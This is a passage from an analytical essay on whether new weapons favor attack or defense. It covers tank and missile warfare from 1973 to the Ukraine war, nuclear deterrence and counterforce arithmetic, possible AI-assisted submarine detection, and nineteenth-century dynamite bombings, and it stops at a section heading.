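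In 1967, the Israelis had used tanks without infantry support to defeat Egyptian infantry, and they tried the same tactic in 1973. According to the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), about half of Israel's 293 tanks in the Sinai were out of action within 36 hours. On 8 October, an armored battalion charged into an ambush, and nearly all its tanks were destroyed or damaged. Israel also lost about 50 aircraft in the first three days. Some observers concluded that the tank was obsolete and that missiles now prevented aircraft from supporting an army.

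The CIA's count of what destroyed the tanks did not support this. Enemy tanks hit 90% of the Arab tanks destroyed in the war and at least 75% of the Israeli ones. Israeli crews also learned within days how to counter the Sagger. One tank in each formation watched for launches and warned the others to take cover. Because the operator had to guide the missile all the way to its target, firing at the launch point could make him miss. The best solution was the old practice of sending infantry with the tanks to deal with the missile teams.

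The count shows that tanks were still the main threat to other tanks, but not that attacking had become easy, since tanks also fire from defensive positions. On 14 October, Egyptian armor attacked from its positions east of the canal and reportedly lost 200 tanks in a day. Egypt had succeeded earlier by advancing a short distance, digging in and letting the Israelis attack. The invaders who carried Maxim guns into Africa had also fought defensive battles as part of an offensive war.

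The evidence on aircraft is similar. Israel lost fewer aircraft per sortie in 1973 than in 1967, when Arab air defenses had been rudimentary. But Arab anti-aircraft missiles disrupted Israeli attacks, and Israeli aircraft did far less damage to Arab ground forces than they had in 1967. The CIA concluded that the air defenses had achieved their main aim, even though they had not made flying more dangerous.

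Israel found a way to suppress such defenses within nine years. On 9 June 1982, during its invasion of Lebanon, it attacked 19 Syrian missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley. Israeli drones flew ahead as decoys, and Syrian crews switched on their radars to track them, which revealed where the batteries were. The Israelis then jammed the radars, fired missiles that homed on their signals and bombed the launchers. They destroyed most of the batteries that day without losing an aircraft to them, and in the following days they shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft.

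The Syrians had made this easier by leaving mobile launchers in the same places for long periods. The attack showed that a skilled air force could defeat the missiles that had caused so much trouble in 1973, but not that every air force could.

### The Gulf War and the price of mistakes

In 1991, guided weapons seemed to favor attack. An American-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for nearly six weeks, then drove them out of Kuwait in a ground campaign of about 100 hours. Fewer than one in ten of the bombs it dropped were guided, but videos of the guided ones hitting their targets shaped how people remembered the war. Published forecasts of the coalition's losses were too high, the most accurate by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten.

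Many American analysts concluded that a "revolution in military affairs" had begun, in which long-range precision strikes and better information would replace the armored breakthrough. Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* describes how the wars in Bosnia and Kosovo strengthened the view that the United States could achieve its goals largely through air power, although local ground forces had fought in both.

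In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) disputed this reading of the Gulf War. The bombing had destroyed about 48% of Iraq's tanks in the theater but less than 24% of those belonging to the Republican Guard, its best troops. About 2,000 tanks survived, at least 600 of them in units that fought back. New tanks could not fully explain the result either. The U.S. Marines mostly used a 1960s model without heat-detecting sights, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army. And in exercises in California, Army units with the newest tanks usually lost to a well-trained opposing force that simulated older Soviet tanks.

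In Biddle's view, advanced weapons had made the Iraqis' mistakes more damaging. The Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles made the tanks easy to see from thousands of meters away and did not stop American shells. Many crews had learned to leave their vehicles during air raids. They had no warning of the ground attack, so they were probably in shelters when the American tanks opened fire.

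He simulated 73 Easting, a tank battle in which a small American force destroyed a Republican Guard brigade during a sandstorm. Between runs, he varied the two Iraqi mistakes and two American advantages, which were thermal (heat-detecting) sights and control of the air.

| Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning | Thermal sights and control of the air | 2 |
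| No warning | Thermal sights and control of the air | 5 |
| Poor positions | Thermal sights and control of the air | About 2 |
| Neither | Thermal sights and control of the air | Almost 50 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Control of the air | 16 |
| Poor positions | Control of the air | 39 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Neither | 40 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Both, but with a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

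When the simulated Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles. The improved defense worked largely by hiding. Iraqi tanks stayed below ground level until their crews could see a target, so the Americans' thermal sights had nothing to detect at long range.

These results are less reassuring for defenders than Biddle suggested. Against an attacker with both advantages, correcting only one mistake barely helped the defender, and few armies can count on avoiding both. The simulations also cover only one battle, fought on nearly flat desert where hiding is difficult.

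### Claims about drones after 2020

In autumn 2020, Azerbaijan fought Armenia for 44 days over the region of Nagorno-Karabakh and won back much of the territory it had lost in the 1990s. It used Turkish TB2 drones, which carry small guided bombs, and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it. Videos of burning tanks spread widely. Commentators again predicted the end of the tank, and some argued that cheap drones would help weak states against strong ones and make close combat unnecessary.

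Calcara and colleagues tested these claims against the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. If drones had an inherent advantage over air defenses, they should have done well in all three. But Turkish and Russian defenses shot down many drones in Syria, and several of the drone types Azerbaijan used had suffered losses in the earlier wars.

The difference in Nagorno-Karabakh was Armenia's air defense. Most of its missile systems dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and some could not detect small targets. Its units also shared too little information, so one might detect a drone but be unable to reach it. Azerbaijan sent old, remotely controlled crop dusters ahead. When Armenian crews turned on their radars to track the aircraft, they revealed their positions, as the Syrians had in 1982. Drones and missiles then destroyed about 60 air-defense systems in the first phase of the war. Drones became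 less effective once Armenia introduced better missiles and jammers, but these came too late and were too few to change the result.

The war did not show drones helping the weaker side either. Azerbaijan spent $2.2 billion on defense in 2020, more than three times as much as Armenia, and had Turkish equipment and advisers. It won the decisive battle with infantry. About 400 special forces soldiers marched for five days through forests and ravines to the town of Shusha, then fought for it street by street.

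The study makes a strong case that drones did not win these wars alone, but it covers only large drones that fly at medium altitude for many hours. *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues, 2023) also limits its argument to these drones. An air-defense crew can justify firing a missile at a TB2, which costs millions of dollars, but this is harder to justify against a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

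In *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, Hammes (2021) accepted that drones mattered a great deal but argued that they would mainly help defenders. A defender can watch the battlefield through cameras, satellites and drones without sending out signals, and need not reveal its position until it fires. An attacker has to move, which exposes it to weapons of increasingly long range. Defenders can also concentrate fire from weapons that are spread out, so they don't have to gather troops where the enemy might find them.

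He extended the argument to naval warfare, since missile launchers on land can hide among buildings and hills while ships are in the open. In April 2022, Ukraine sank the Russian cruiser *Moskva* with missiles fired from land, which fits his prediction.

His argument is weaker for air bases. He recognized that missiles and drones could threaten them almost anywhere in the world, and he hoped that lasers and microwave weapons would protect them, though he acknowledged that these still faced many problems. He treated Azerbaijan's victory as an exception, because Armenia had relied on outdated weapons and ideas. That exception is large, because many defenders fail to keep their weapons and ideas up to date, and defense has the advantage only if they do.

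### The front in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested these arguments in a much larger war. TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles and air defenses in the first weeks but became much less useful once Russia organized its air defenses. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology*, took the early fighting as further evidence that large drones were vulnerable.

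Both armies then adopted much smaller drones. Some watch the front and direct artillery. Others, known as first-person-view (FPV) drones, carry explosives and a camera, and an operator wearing video goggles flies them into a target. A basic FPV drone costs about $500.

In March 2024, Pettyjohn's *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* concluded that drones had not fundamentally changed the character of war and would not decide who won. Three months later, *Swarms over the Strait*, from CNAS, the American research institute where Pettyjohn worked, repeated that drones had "not yet revolutionized warfare".

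Small drones became more important after that. In February 2025, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. They also estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, and that most that hit armored vehicles did not destroy them.

The two findings are compatible because the drones are cheap. If 30% of them reach an armored vehicle and a third of those destroy it, each drone has a 10% chance of success. Destroying the vehicle then takes ten drones on average, which cost $5,000 in total, while a modern tank costs well over $1 million.

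Jamming can undo the advantage of guidance. Daniel Patt, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, told the U.S. Congress in 2024 that a satellite-guided American artillery shell hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after the Russians had adapted, the rate was 6%. The average number of shells per hit therefore rose from 1.4 to nearly 17.

Most FPV drones were vulnerable too, because they depended on radio links. From 2024, Russia used growing numbers of drones that unwound a thin optical fiber behind them, often for 10 kilometers or more. The fiber carried the video and the operator's commands, so there was no radio signal to jam or detect. But the fiber added weight and could snag or break. In early 2025, these drones made the main road supplying Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region very dangerous, which contributed to the troops' retreat in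 March. Both armies hung nets over roads and tried to find and kill drone operators, who had become some of the most valuable targets at the front.

The front in Ukraine moved slowly, and Russia captured less than 1% of the country's territory in 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Russia's main offensives since early 2024 had advanced by an average of 15 to 70 meters a day. Even at 70 meters a day, gaining one kilometer takes about two weeks. The German offensive of March 1918 advanced up to 64 kilometers (40 miles) in about the same time.

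Drones were one reason for this, since they could attack vehicles many kilometers behind the front and made it hard to gather a large force without the enemy noticing. Minefields, trenches and artillery also slowed attackers, and neither side controlled the air. Attackers responded by advancing in twos and threes, on foot or on motorcycles, and by using bad weather as cover. In November 2025, Russian troops entered the city of Pokrovsk in fog that hid them from drones. Such groups could slip between defensive positions, but they were too small to push far beyond them.

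Ukraine's surprise attack on Kursk in August 2024 shows that faster advances were still possible. Ukraine captured roughly 1,000 square kilometers in about two weeks, although both sides already had large numbers of FPV drones. Russia had few troops there and had not expected an attack. Drones therefore helped defenders most in places they were already watching. These figures run only to the start of 2026 and may not describe later fighting, because both armies changed their equipment and tactics every few months.

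### Strikes behind the front

While the front hardly moved, both sides attacked targets hundreds of kilometers behind it. The main long-range Russian drone was the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia also built itself. It carries about 50 kilograms of explosives and flies at less than 200 kilometers an hour. Outside estimates of its cost mostly range from $20,000 to $50,000.

A Patriot interceptor, one of the few weapons Ukraine had that could stop a ballistic missile, costs about $4 million, more than 100 times as much as a $35,000 drone. Supply was an even bigger problem than cost. The manufacturer delivered about 500 of the newest Patriot interceptors to all its customers combined in 2024. Russia launched more drones than that on each of several nights in 2025.

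Ukraine therefore saved Patriots for missiles wherever it could and used cheaper defenses, such as jammers and truck-mounted machine guns, against drones. In 2025, it began using large numbers of interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. If one costs $3,000 and succeeds a third of the time, each interception costs $9,000 on average, about a quarter of the price of a Shahed. That favors the defender, but the comparison leaves out the cost of radars, crews and interceptors stationed where the enemy does not attack.

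Spending $4 million to stop a $35,000 drone can be worthwhile if the drone would otherwise destroy a power station or an apartment building. The attacker also pays for the drones that fail. Ukraine reported that Russia launched 810 drones on the night of 6–7 September 2025 and that Ukrainian defenses stopped 747 of them, or 92%. At $35,000 each, the 810 drones would have cost about $28 million, or about $450,000 for each of the 63 that got through. The true figure was probably lower, because some were cheap decoys. A large electrical transformer can cost several million dollars and take more than a year to replace, so the attack could still have been worth the money.

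Ukraine's long-range attacks worked similarly. From January to October 2025, its drones hit more than half of Russia's large oil refineries, including some over 1,000 kilometers from the border. Air defenses could protect some sites well, but Russia had too many refineries, depots and factories to protect them all.

Guided weapons had different effects at the front and far behind it because the targets were different. At the front, soldiers could hide until they had to move, and attackers had to move more than defenders. Targets far behind the front, such as refineries, don't move, so the attacker knows their coordinates before launch. Long-range attacks therefore depended mostly on getting past the defenses, and the attacker could choose which ones to face.

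Analysts who call the war in Ukraine defense-dominant usually mean that taking territory required heavy losses, while those who call it offense-dominant usually mean that destroying targets far behind the front was fairly cheap. Both descriptions fit the evidence, but being able to destroy distant targets cheaply does not mean that strikes can win a war. By the start of 2026, nearly four years of Russian strikes had killed thousands of civilians and repeatedly cut off electricity and heating without forcing Ukraine to surrender.

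The war also showed that striking first can bring a large gain even when defense on the ground is strong. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used 117 small drones, hidden in trucks it had smuggled into Russia, to attack several air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials thought it had hit closer to 20 and destroyed about half of those. Many were bombers parked in the open, and some belonged to the force Russia relied on to deliver nuclear weapons.

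## Nuclear missiles: retaliation in place of defense

On 6 August 1945, an American bomber destroyed most of Hiroshima with a single bomb. By the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could hit each other with far more powerful bombs by missile in about half an hour, and neither could stop more than a few of the other's missiles. No technology had ever favored attack so heavily, judged by the cost of killing people on a large scale. Yet many scholars, including Jervis, Van Evera and Glaser, class nuclear weapons as favoring defense.

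Deterrence by punishment means preventing an attack by threatening harm in return, not by being able to stop it. The reasoning is that an attack makes no sense if the attacker's own country will be destroyed in turn. Levy pointed out that this kind of deterrence gives the idea of a defensive advantage a different meaning from the one it had before 1945.

### How retaliation came to count as defense

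J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, called it "a weapon for aggressors" and thought surprise and terror were part of its nature. The American strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946) that Oppenheimer was right only if the attacker had no reason to fear retaliation. A country gains little by destroying its enemy's cities a few hours before it loses its own. It could evacuate its people as it attacked, but it would still lose its factories and homes. Brodie concluded that the chief purpose of armed forces had to change from winning wars to preventing them.

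He did not think the bomb would prevent war by itself. A country that could use it without fear of retaliation would be more likely to attack, and he especially feared that one country might secretly keep its bombs after every country had agreed to give them up. He therefore wanted the United States to make sure it could strike back after an attack.

Strategists call this ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. Jervis gave four reasons why the result resembles a strong defense when both sides have it:

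- Security is cheap. In the 1970s, deterring a direct attack cost the United States less than 1% of its national output.
- Both sides can have it at the same time.
- Neither side has to respond quickly when the other buys more weapons, because protecting its own forces costs much less than threatening them.
- Neither side gains by striking first in a crisis.

Glaser likewise argued that forces able to retaliate cost much less than forces able to take that ability away. If an attack counts as successful only when the attacker's own cities survive, the attacker-to-defender cost ratio is very high. This is the basis of the nuclear revolution thesis, which holds that countries with second-strike capabilities cannot win wars against each other and should therefore rarely fight them.

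### What the argument assumes

Retaliation has to be likely to deter an attack, though Brodie thought a good chance of it was enough, or even the attacker's belief in one. The main objection to relying on retaliation is that carrying out the threat may be irrational. Suppose an attacker destroys most of a country's missiles but spares its cities. If the victim fires its remaining missiles at the attacker's cities, it will lose its own cities in return. The threat is even harder to believe when a country makes it on behalf of an ally.

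Jervis replied that no government can count on a nuclear war staying limited unless its enemy has agreed to limits. In an attack, the victim might not be able to tell how large the strike was. *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later* points out that the victim might then fire all its weapons for fear of losing them. This possibility makes the threat more believable, but it also makes any use of nuclear weapons more dangerous.

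The Soviet Union tried to make retaliation more certain with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Армагедон на автопилот* ("Armageddon on Autopilot"), explain that if the system detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership, it could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator. Automation could also help an aggressor. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and the public about a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. Respondents found the threat more credible when an automated system would carry it out.

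Enough weapons also have to survive the first strike. In the 1950s, both sides relied on bombers and missiles that a surprise attack could have destroyed on the ground. Jervis thought the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood this. Most of the later dispute is about whether new technology could make nuclear forces that vulnerable again.

Deterrence by punishment also requires an attacker who cares about what retaliation would destroy. Brodie accepted that desperate or irresponsible people might again come to power, but hoped that the generals they depended on would refuse to follow them. Lieber and another political scientist, Daryl Press, argue in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that a leader who is losing a conventional war to the United States may expect prison or death. Using a nuclear weapon to force a ceasefire could then seem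 safer than accepting defeat. NATO planned to do much the same if it was losing a war in Europe. Retaliation may also have no target if the attackers have no country of their own.

Finally, the victim has to know who attacked. Brodie thought it almost preposterous to doubt that it would, because an attack would follow a period of obvious hostility and there were only two or three great powers. His argument is weaker now that nine countries have nuclear weapons. Satellites can usually trace a missile fired from land, but a missile from a submarine or a bomb hidden on a ship would be harder to attribute quickly.

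### How many missiles survive a first strike

Suppose a country keeps 1,000 missiles in underground concrete silos. An enemy plans a counterforce attack, which targets the other side's weapons, especially its nuclear weapons, before they can be used. The enemy aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target. If the warheads succeed or fail independently, each silo survives with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so about 40 missiles are left.

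| Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silos left after one warhead each | After two each | After three each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 910 | 828 | 754 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 1 |

The balance also depends on how many warheads each missile carries. An attacker needs 2,000 single-warhead missiles to destroy 960 enemy missiles, but only 200 if each carries ten warheads that can hit separate targets. Many analysts in the 1970s opposed such multiple-warhead missiles because they could give an advantage to the side that struck first.

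The assumption that warheads fail independently favors the attacker. Suppose the 80% figure combines an 89% chance that a missile works with a 90% chance that its warhead then destroys the silo. If both warheads aimed at a silo travel on the same missile, neither arrives when that missile fails, and about 120 missiles survive the attack instead of 40. An attacker can avoid this by putting the two warheads on different missiles, but an aiming error that affects every missile would remain a problem. Leitenberg (2026) lists reliability and accuracy among the obstacles to an effective counterforce attack, along with fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next. The defender might also launch its missiles before the warheads arrive, in which case many warheads would hit empty silos.

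Submarines make the attacker's task much harder. Suppose the defender also has five submarines at sea with 100 warheads each, and the attacker has a 90% chance of sinking each one. The chance of sinking all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least 100 warheads survive. The attacker now has the same problem as a good air defense, which can shoot down most bombers and still let a few through.

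Even 40 missiles could do enormous damage. The Hiroshima bomb killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945, and most modern warheads are several times as powerful. If each of the 40 missiles carries one warhead and three-quarters of them work, the attacker could lose 30 cities. Probably nothing a government could gain from an attack would be worth that loss.

Jervis saw a further advantage in submarines. Missiles in silos can be used to destroy cities in retaliation or other silos in a first strike, so building more of them alarms the other side. Missiles on submarines can't easily be used to destroy other submarines. If both sides kept their missiles at sea, each could build as many as it wanted without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. But each would have to be careful with its anti-submarine forces, which it might want for protecting ordinary shipping.

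### Why protecting cities can be destabilizing

If peace depends on both sides being vulnerable, a country that protects its people threatens the other side's ability to deter it. Jervis therefore reversed the usual view, classing city defenses as offensive and weapons aimed at cities as defensive.

Suppose a country has 160 interceptors, each with a 50% chance of stopping a missile, and its enemy has 1,000 missiles. If the enemy fires them all first, the interceptors stop about 80 and the other 920 get through. But if the country strikes first and leaves the enemy only 40 missiles, it can fire four interceptors at each. Each missile then has a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance of getting through, so two or three reach their targets. The interceptors are therefore nearly useless unless the country strikes first. Knowing this, the enemy may build more missiles or plan to launch them sooner.

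Shelters and evacuation plans can have a similar effect. Brodie noted that if one country emptied its cities before attacking, the other would do the same. An evacuation meant only as a precaution could look like preparation for a first strike. Existing shelters are less alarming, but they would also reduce the harm from retaliation.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted much of this reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. It allowed each side two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 agreement reduced the limit to one area per side. The Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow, while the United States built one to protect a missile field in North Dakota and closed it within months. Jervis noted that some supporters of arms control had favored defending silos, because this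 protects a country's ability to retaliate without shielding its population from the other side's retaliation.

In 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, which he hoped would make nuclear missiles obsolete. His adviser Paul Nitze said that any such defense should be able to survive a direct attack and should cost less to expand than the missiles needed to overcome it. No proposed system clearly met the second condition.

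*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) illustrates the problem with a $1 million missile that takes a $10 million interceptor to stop. Decoys make this worse because in space, without air to slow it down, a light balloon travels as fast as a warhead. If a missile releases one warhead and nine balloons that sensors can't tell apart, the defender needs at least ten interceptors, costing $100 million, to stop that one missile. These prices are hypothetical, and better sensors would reduce the number of interceptors needed, but the attacker starts with a large advantage.

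The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, mainly to build a limited defense against countries such as North Korea. The case for missile defense is much stronger against these countries because they have fewer missiles and simpler decoys. But a larger rival can't be sure that the defense will stay limited. Schwartz and Horowitz describe several unusual weapons that Russia is developing to get around missile defenses, including underwater drones and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia may have other reasons for building them, but critics of missile defense had predicted this kind of response.

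### Lieber and Press on accuracy and sensors

Lieber and Press argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (International Security) that nuclear forces have become much easier to destroy since the Cold War. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. In the table above, that increase reduces the number of silos that survive two warheads each from 828 to 10.

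Better accuracy also reduces fratricide, in which a warhead misses but still explodes and can interfere with the next one. *Article Review 88* (Ludvik, 2017) summarizes Lieber and Press's reasoning. If modern warheads fail only in flight and never miss, the attacker can aim several at each silo. The attacker can also use smaller bombs and explode them high enough to produce little fallout, so far fewer civilians would die. Lieber and Press worry that this makes a first strike more tempting.

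In 2006, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press applied a Cold War model to a surprise American attack on Russia. The model had once shown that neither side could disarm the other, but the new results suggested that the United States could destroy Russia's entire long-range arsenal. Lieber and Press also think a strike could destroy 200 hardened silos. If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its silo and failures are independent, two warheads per silo would leave two silos intact on average, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be only 13%. Three per silo would raise this chance to 82%. Four would raise it to 98% and take 800 warheads, which the United States has.

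Mobile missiles are harder to attack than fixed ones. In 1991, the coalition fighting Iraq had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have since made hiding much harder. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they analyzed how much of North Korea's road network such sensors could watch. But as Ludvik points out, they admitted in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to Russia or China, because those countries are so much larger.

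Submarines are the weakest part of Lieber and Press's case. The United States sometimes followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during the Cold War, so submarines are not always safe. But modern submarines are quieter, and the evidence on how well navies can track them is secret. Snyder and Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder et al., 2019) that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical reason to think that American missile submarines were vulnerable.

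Lieber and Press accept that many countries could make their forces much safer with enough time and motivation. Their evidence is therefore strongest for countries with few missiles and a much richer enemy. A country like North Korea may not be able to afford enough silos, launchers and submarines to keep its arsenal safe, while Russia and China probably can.

Even a vulnerable arsenal may deter an attack. Ludvik notes that stronger countries have considered disarming strikes on small nuclear powers but have never carried one out, partly because of conventional forces, allies and moral objections. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes optimists who think a small chance of retaliation can be enough. If an attacker sees a 10% chance that one surviving missile will kill a million people, it must expect 100,000 deaths on average. But a vulnerable country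 may be tempted to use its weapons before it loses them, and a small chance of retaliation might not deter an enemy who expects it to do so.

### Could AI help find the missiles?

AI could help an attacker find hidden forces by combining data from many sensors. On an 80,000 Hours podcast published in March 2026, the policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discussed how this might work against submarines. An AI system could combine underwater sound recordings, measurements of small changes in the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite images of surface wakes. Underwater drones could then follow any submarine it found.

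They doubted that this would work reliably. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. Suppose an AI system divides the search area into a million patches and checks each one once a day. If it wrongly reports a submarine in 0.1% of the empty patches, it produces about 1,000 false reports a day for a handful of real submarines. A second sensor with the same error rate would reduce these to about one a day, but only if the two sensors made independent mistakes, and a storm could confuse both.

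The defender can respond by jamming sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or using its own drones to protect the waters where its submarines patrol. Winter-Levy cited work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years. But Winter-Levy did not rule out shorter periods in which one side could track the other's submarines, as the United States did during the Cold War.

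To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to find every missile submarine, mobile launcher and silo and destroy them all at almost the same time. A single surviving submarine could carry up to 200 warheads. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that tracking one mobile launcher is much easier than tracking all of them continuously. No government could fully test such a plan before using it. Lalwani asked whether a president would really believe an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

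Pimpale is more worried, mainly because he expects AI to make military equipment cheaper. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, a country with a large lead in AI could cut the cost of developing and making such equipment by a factor of ten. It could then afford large fleets of satellites and underwater drones to find submarines and launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived. If an interceptor cost $100,000 and a missile still cost $1 million, defense would be cheaper than attack. A weaker country could build more missiles, but each one might still cost it more than its rival paid to stop it.

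Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look difficult. At two companies that build and launch rockets, research, development and administration account for about half to two-thirds of spending. Even if AI made all of this free, total costs would fall by only a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of production, including materials and physical work. Pimpale plausibly argues that many components are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them, but his example of a $100,000 interceptor assumes a hundredfold fall in price.

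The evidence so far does not, therefore, show that AI will soon allow a reliable disarming strike against a large nuclear power. But governments could become less confident in their forces long before such a strike is possible. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes American interest in using AI to predict missile launches and disable missiles before they are fired. A country that expects such an attack may put its forces on higher alert or allow more people to order a launch. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the same technologies may also help defenders hide and protect their weapons, but says that nobody yet knows how.

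### What the peace since 1945 can prove

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war, and *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes nuclear deterrence as central to this. The peace between great powers has probably lasted too long to be just luck. If great-power wars had kept happening independently at Fearon's rate for 1815–1913, 0.04 a year, the chance of none between 1953 and 2026 would be about 5%. The count starts at the end of the Korean War in 1953 because American and Chinese troops fought each other in that war.

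This calculation can't show that nuclear weapons caused the peace. Great-power wars had been growing rarer for centuries, and the world after 1945 also had new alliances, more trade and fresh memories of two world wars. Leaders were clearly afraid of nuclear war in crises such as the one over Cuba in 1962, so the weapons probably helped keep the peace, but nobody can say how much.

Nuclear weapons have also not prevented smaller conflicts. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* cites Ukrainian attacks on Russia's nuclear forces, Iranian attacks on Israel, and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. These cases show that a country with a second-strike capability is still exposed to many kinds of attack. They do not contradict the nuclear revolution thesis, because none of them threatened to conquer a nuclear-armed country.

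The past likelihood of nuclear war is even harder to estimate. If the risk had been 1% a year since 1949, when both superpowers first had nuclear weapons, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would be about 46%. At 2% a year, it would be about 21%. The absence of nuclear war so far is therefore consistent with a risk that few people would accept, since even 1% a year makes a nuclear war more likely than not over a century.

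Near-accidents suggest the risk was not negligible. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because the system showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to be much larger. Sunlight reflected from clouds probably caused the alarm. Later that year, the Soviets raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during Able Archer, a NATO exercise. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) attributes the scare partly to bias connected with a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Historians still disagree about how close either incident came to causing war.

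Supporters of deterrence can reply that people stopped these errors in time, perhaps because they knew how much harm a mistake could do. But an alarm that ended well because one officer doubted his equipment is weak evidence that the next one will end well too. AI may make warning systems more accurate, while faster and stealthier missiles leave less time to check their warnings. A government that expects its submarines to survive can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, but one that expects to lose its missiles within minutes has a reason to launch them immediately. Better methods of finding nuclear forces could therefore make false alarms more dangerous, even if nobody plans a first strike.

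## Dynamite and anarchist bombings: destructive power in private hands

Only governments have ever built nuclear weapons, but almost anyone could get dynamite in the late nineteenth century. The Swedish chemist Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867 for mining and construction. It was more powerful than gunpowder and much safer to carry than nitroglycerin, its main ingredient. One person with a bag could do damage that had once required artillery or a cellar full of gunpowder. Unlike a state, that person might also have no city that a government could threaten in return.

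Armies took little interest in dynamite at first because they wanted better long-range guns and found it too unstable for them. It spread through mining and railroad building instead. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021) discusses a history of this process by the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin. Nobel tried to control sales through patents and his own factories, but as many as 125 varieties were soon on the market. Governments hesitated to restrict a product that industry depended on, even after accidents and attacks had shown how dangerous it was.

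### The bombing campaigns

The first sustained campaign came from the Fenians, Irish nationalists who wanted an independent republic. After their uprising failed in 1867, a faction based in the United States turned to bombs. Whelehan's *The Dynamiters* explains that they thought an uprising hurt the Irish more than the British authorities, whereas bombs would spare Ireland and disrupt economic life in Britain. In 1884, they damaged the offices of the police branch hunting them and destroyed some of its files on Fenians. In January 1885, three bombs went off almost together at the House of Commons, Westminster Hall and the Tower of London. The Commons chamber was empty and few people were hurt. Many other bombs failed to explode, and the campaign met more opposition than enthusiasm among Irish nationalists.

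Anarchists, who wanted to abolish the state, took up dynamite for a different purpose. Some believed in "propaganda by the deed", the idea that violent acts would inspire others to revolt. *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed* quotes the Italian anarchist Carlo Cafiero, who in 1880 listed dynamite among the means of permanent revolt, along with the sword and sometimes even the ballot.

Paris suffered a series of bombings between 1892 and 1894. In December 1893, Auguste Vaillant bombed the French parliament. He killed no one, but the government executed him. A few months later, an Italian anarchist fatally stabbed President Sadi Carnot, who had refused to commute Vaillant's sentence. Bombings in Barcelona killed more people, first in an opera house in 1893 and then at a religious procession in 1896. The deadliest anarchist attack came on 16 September 1920, when a large dynamite bomb exploded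 on Wall Street in New York. Several historians suspect an Italian immigrant, Mario Buda, but no court convicted anyone.

| Bombing | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| London Underground, 1883 | None | 70 |
| Parliament and the Tower of London, 1885 | None | Few |
| Barcelona opera house, 1893 | About 20 | About 30 |
| Barcelona procession, 1896 | 12 | More than 60 |
| Wall Street, 1920 | 33 (some counts give 38) | More than 200 |
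| Diana Theatre, Milan, 1923 | 21 | 172 |

### How many people died, and how many expected to

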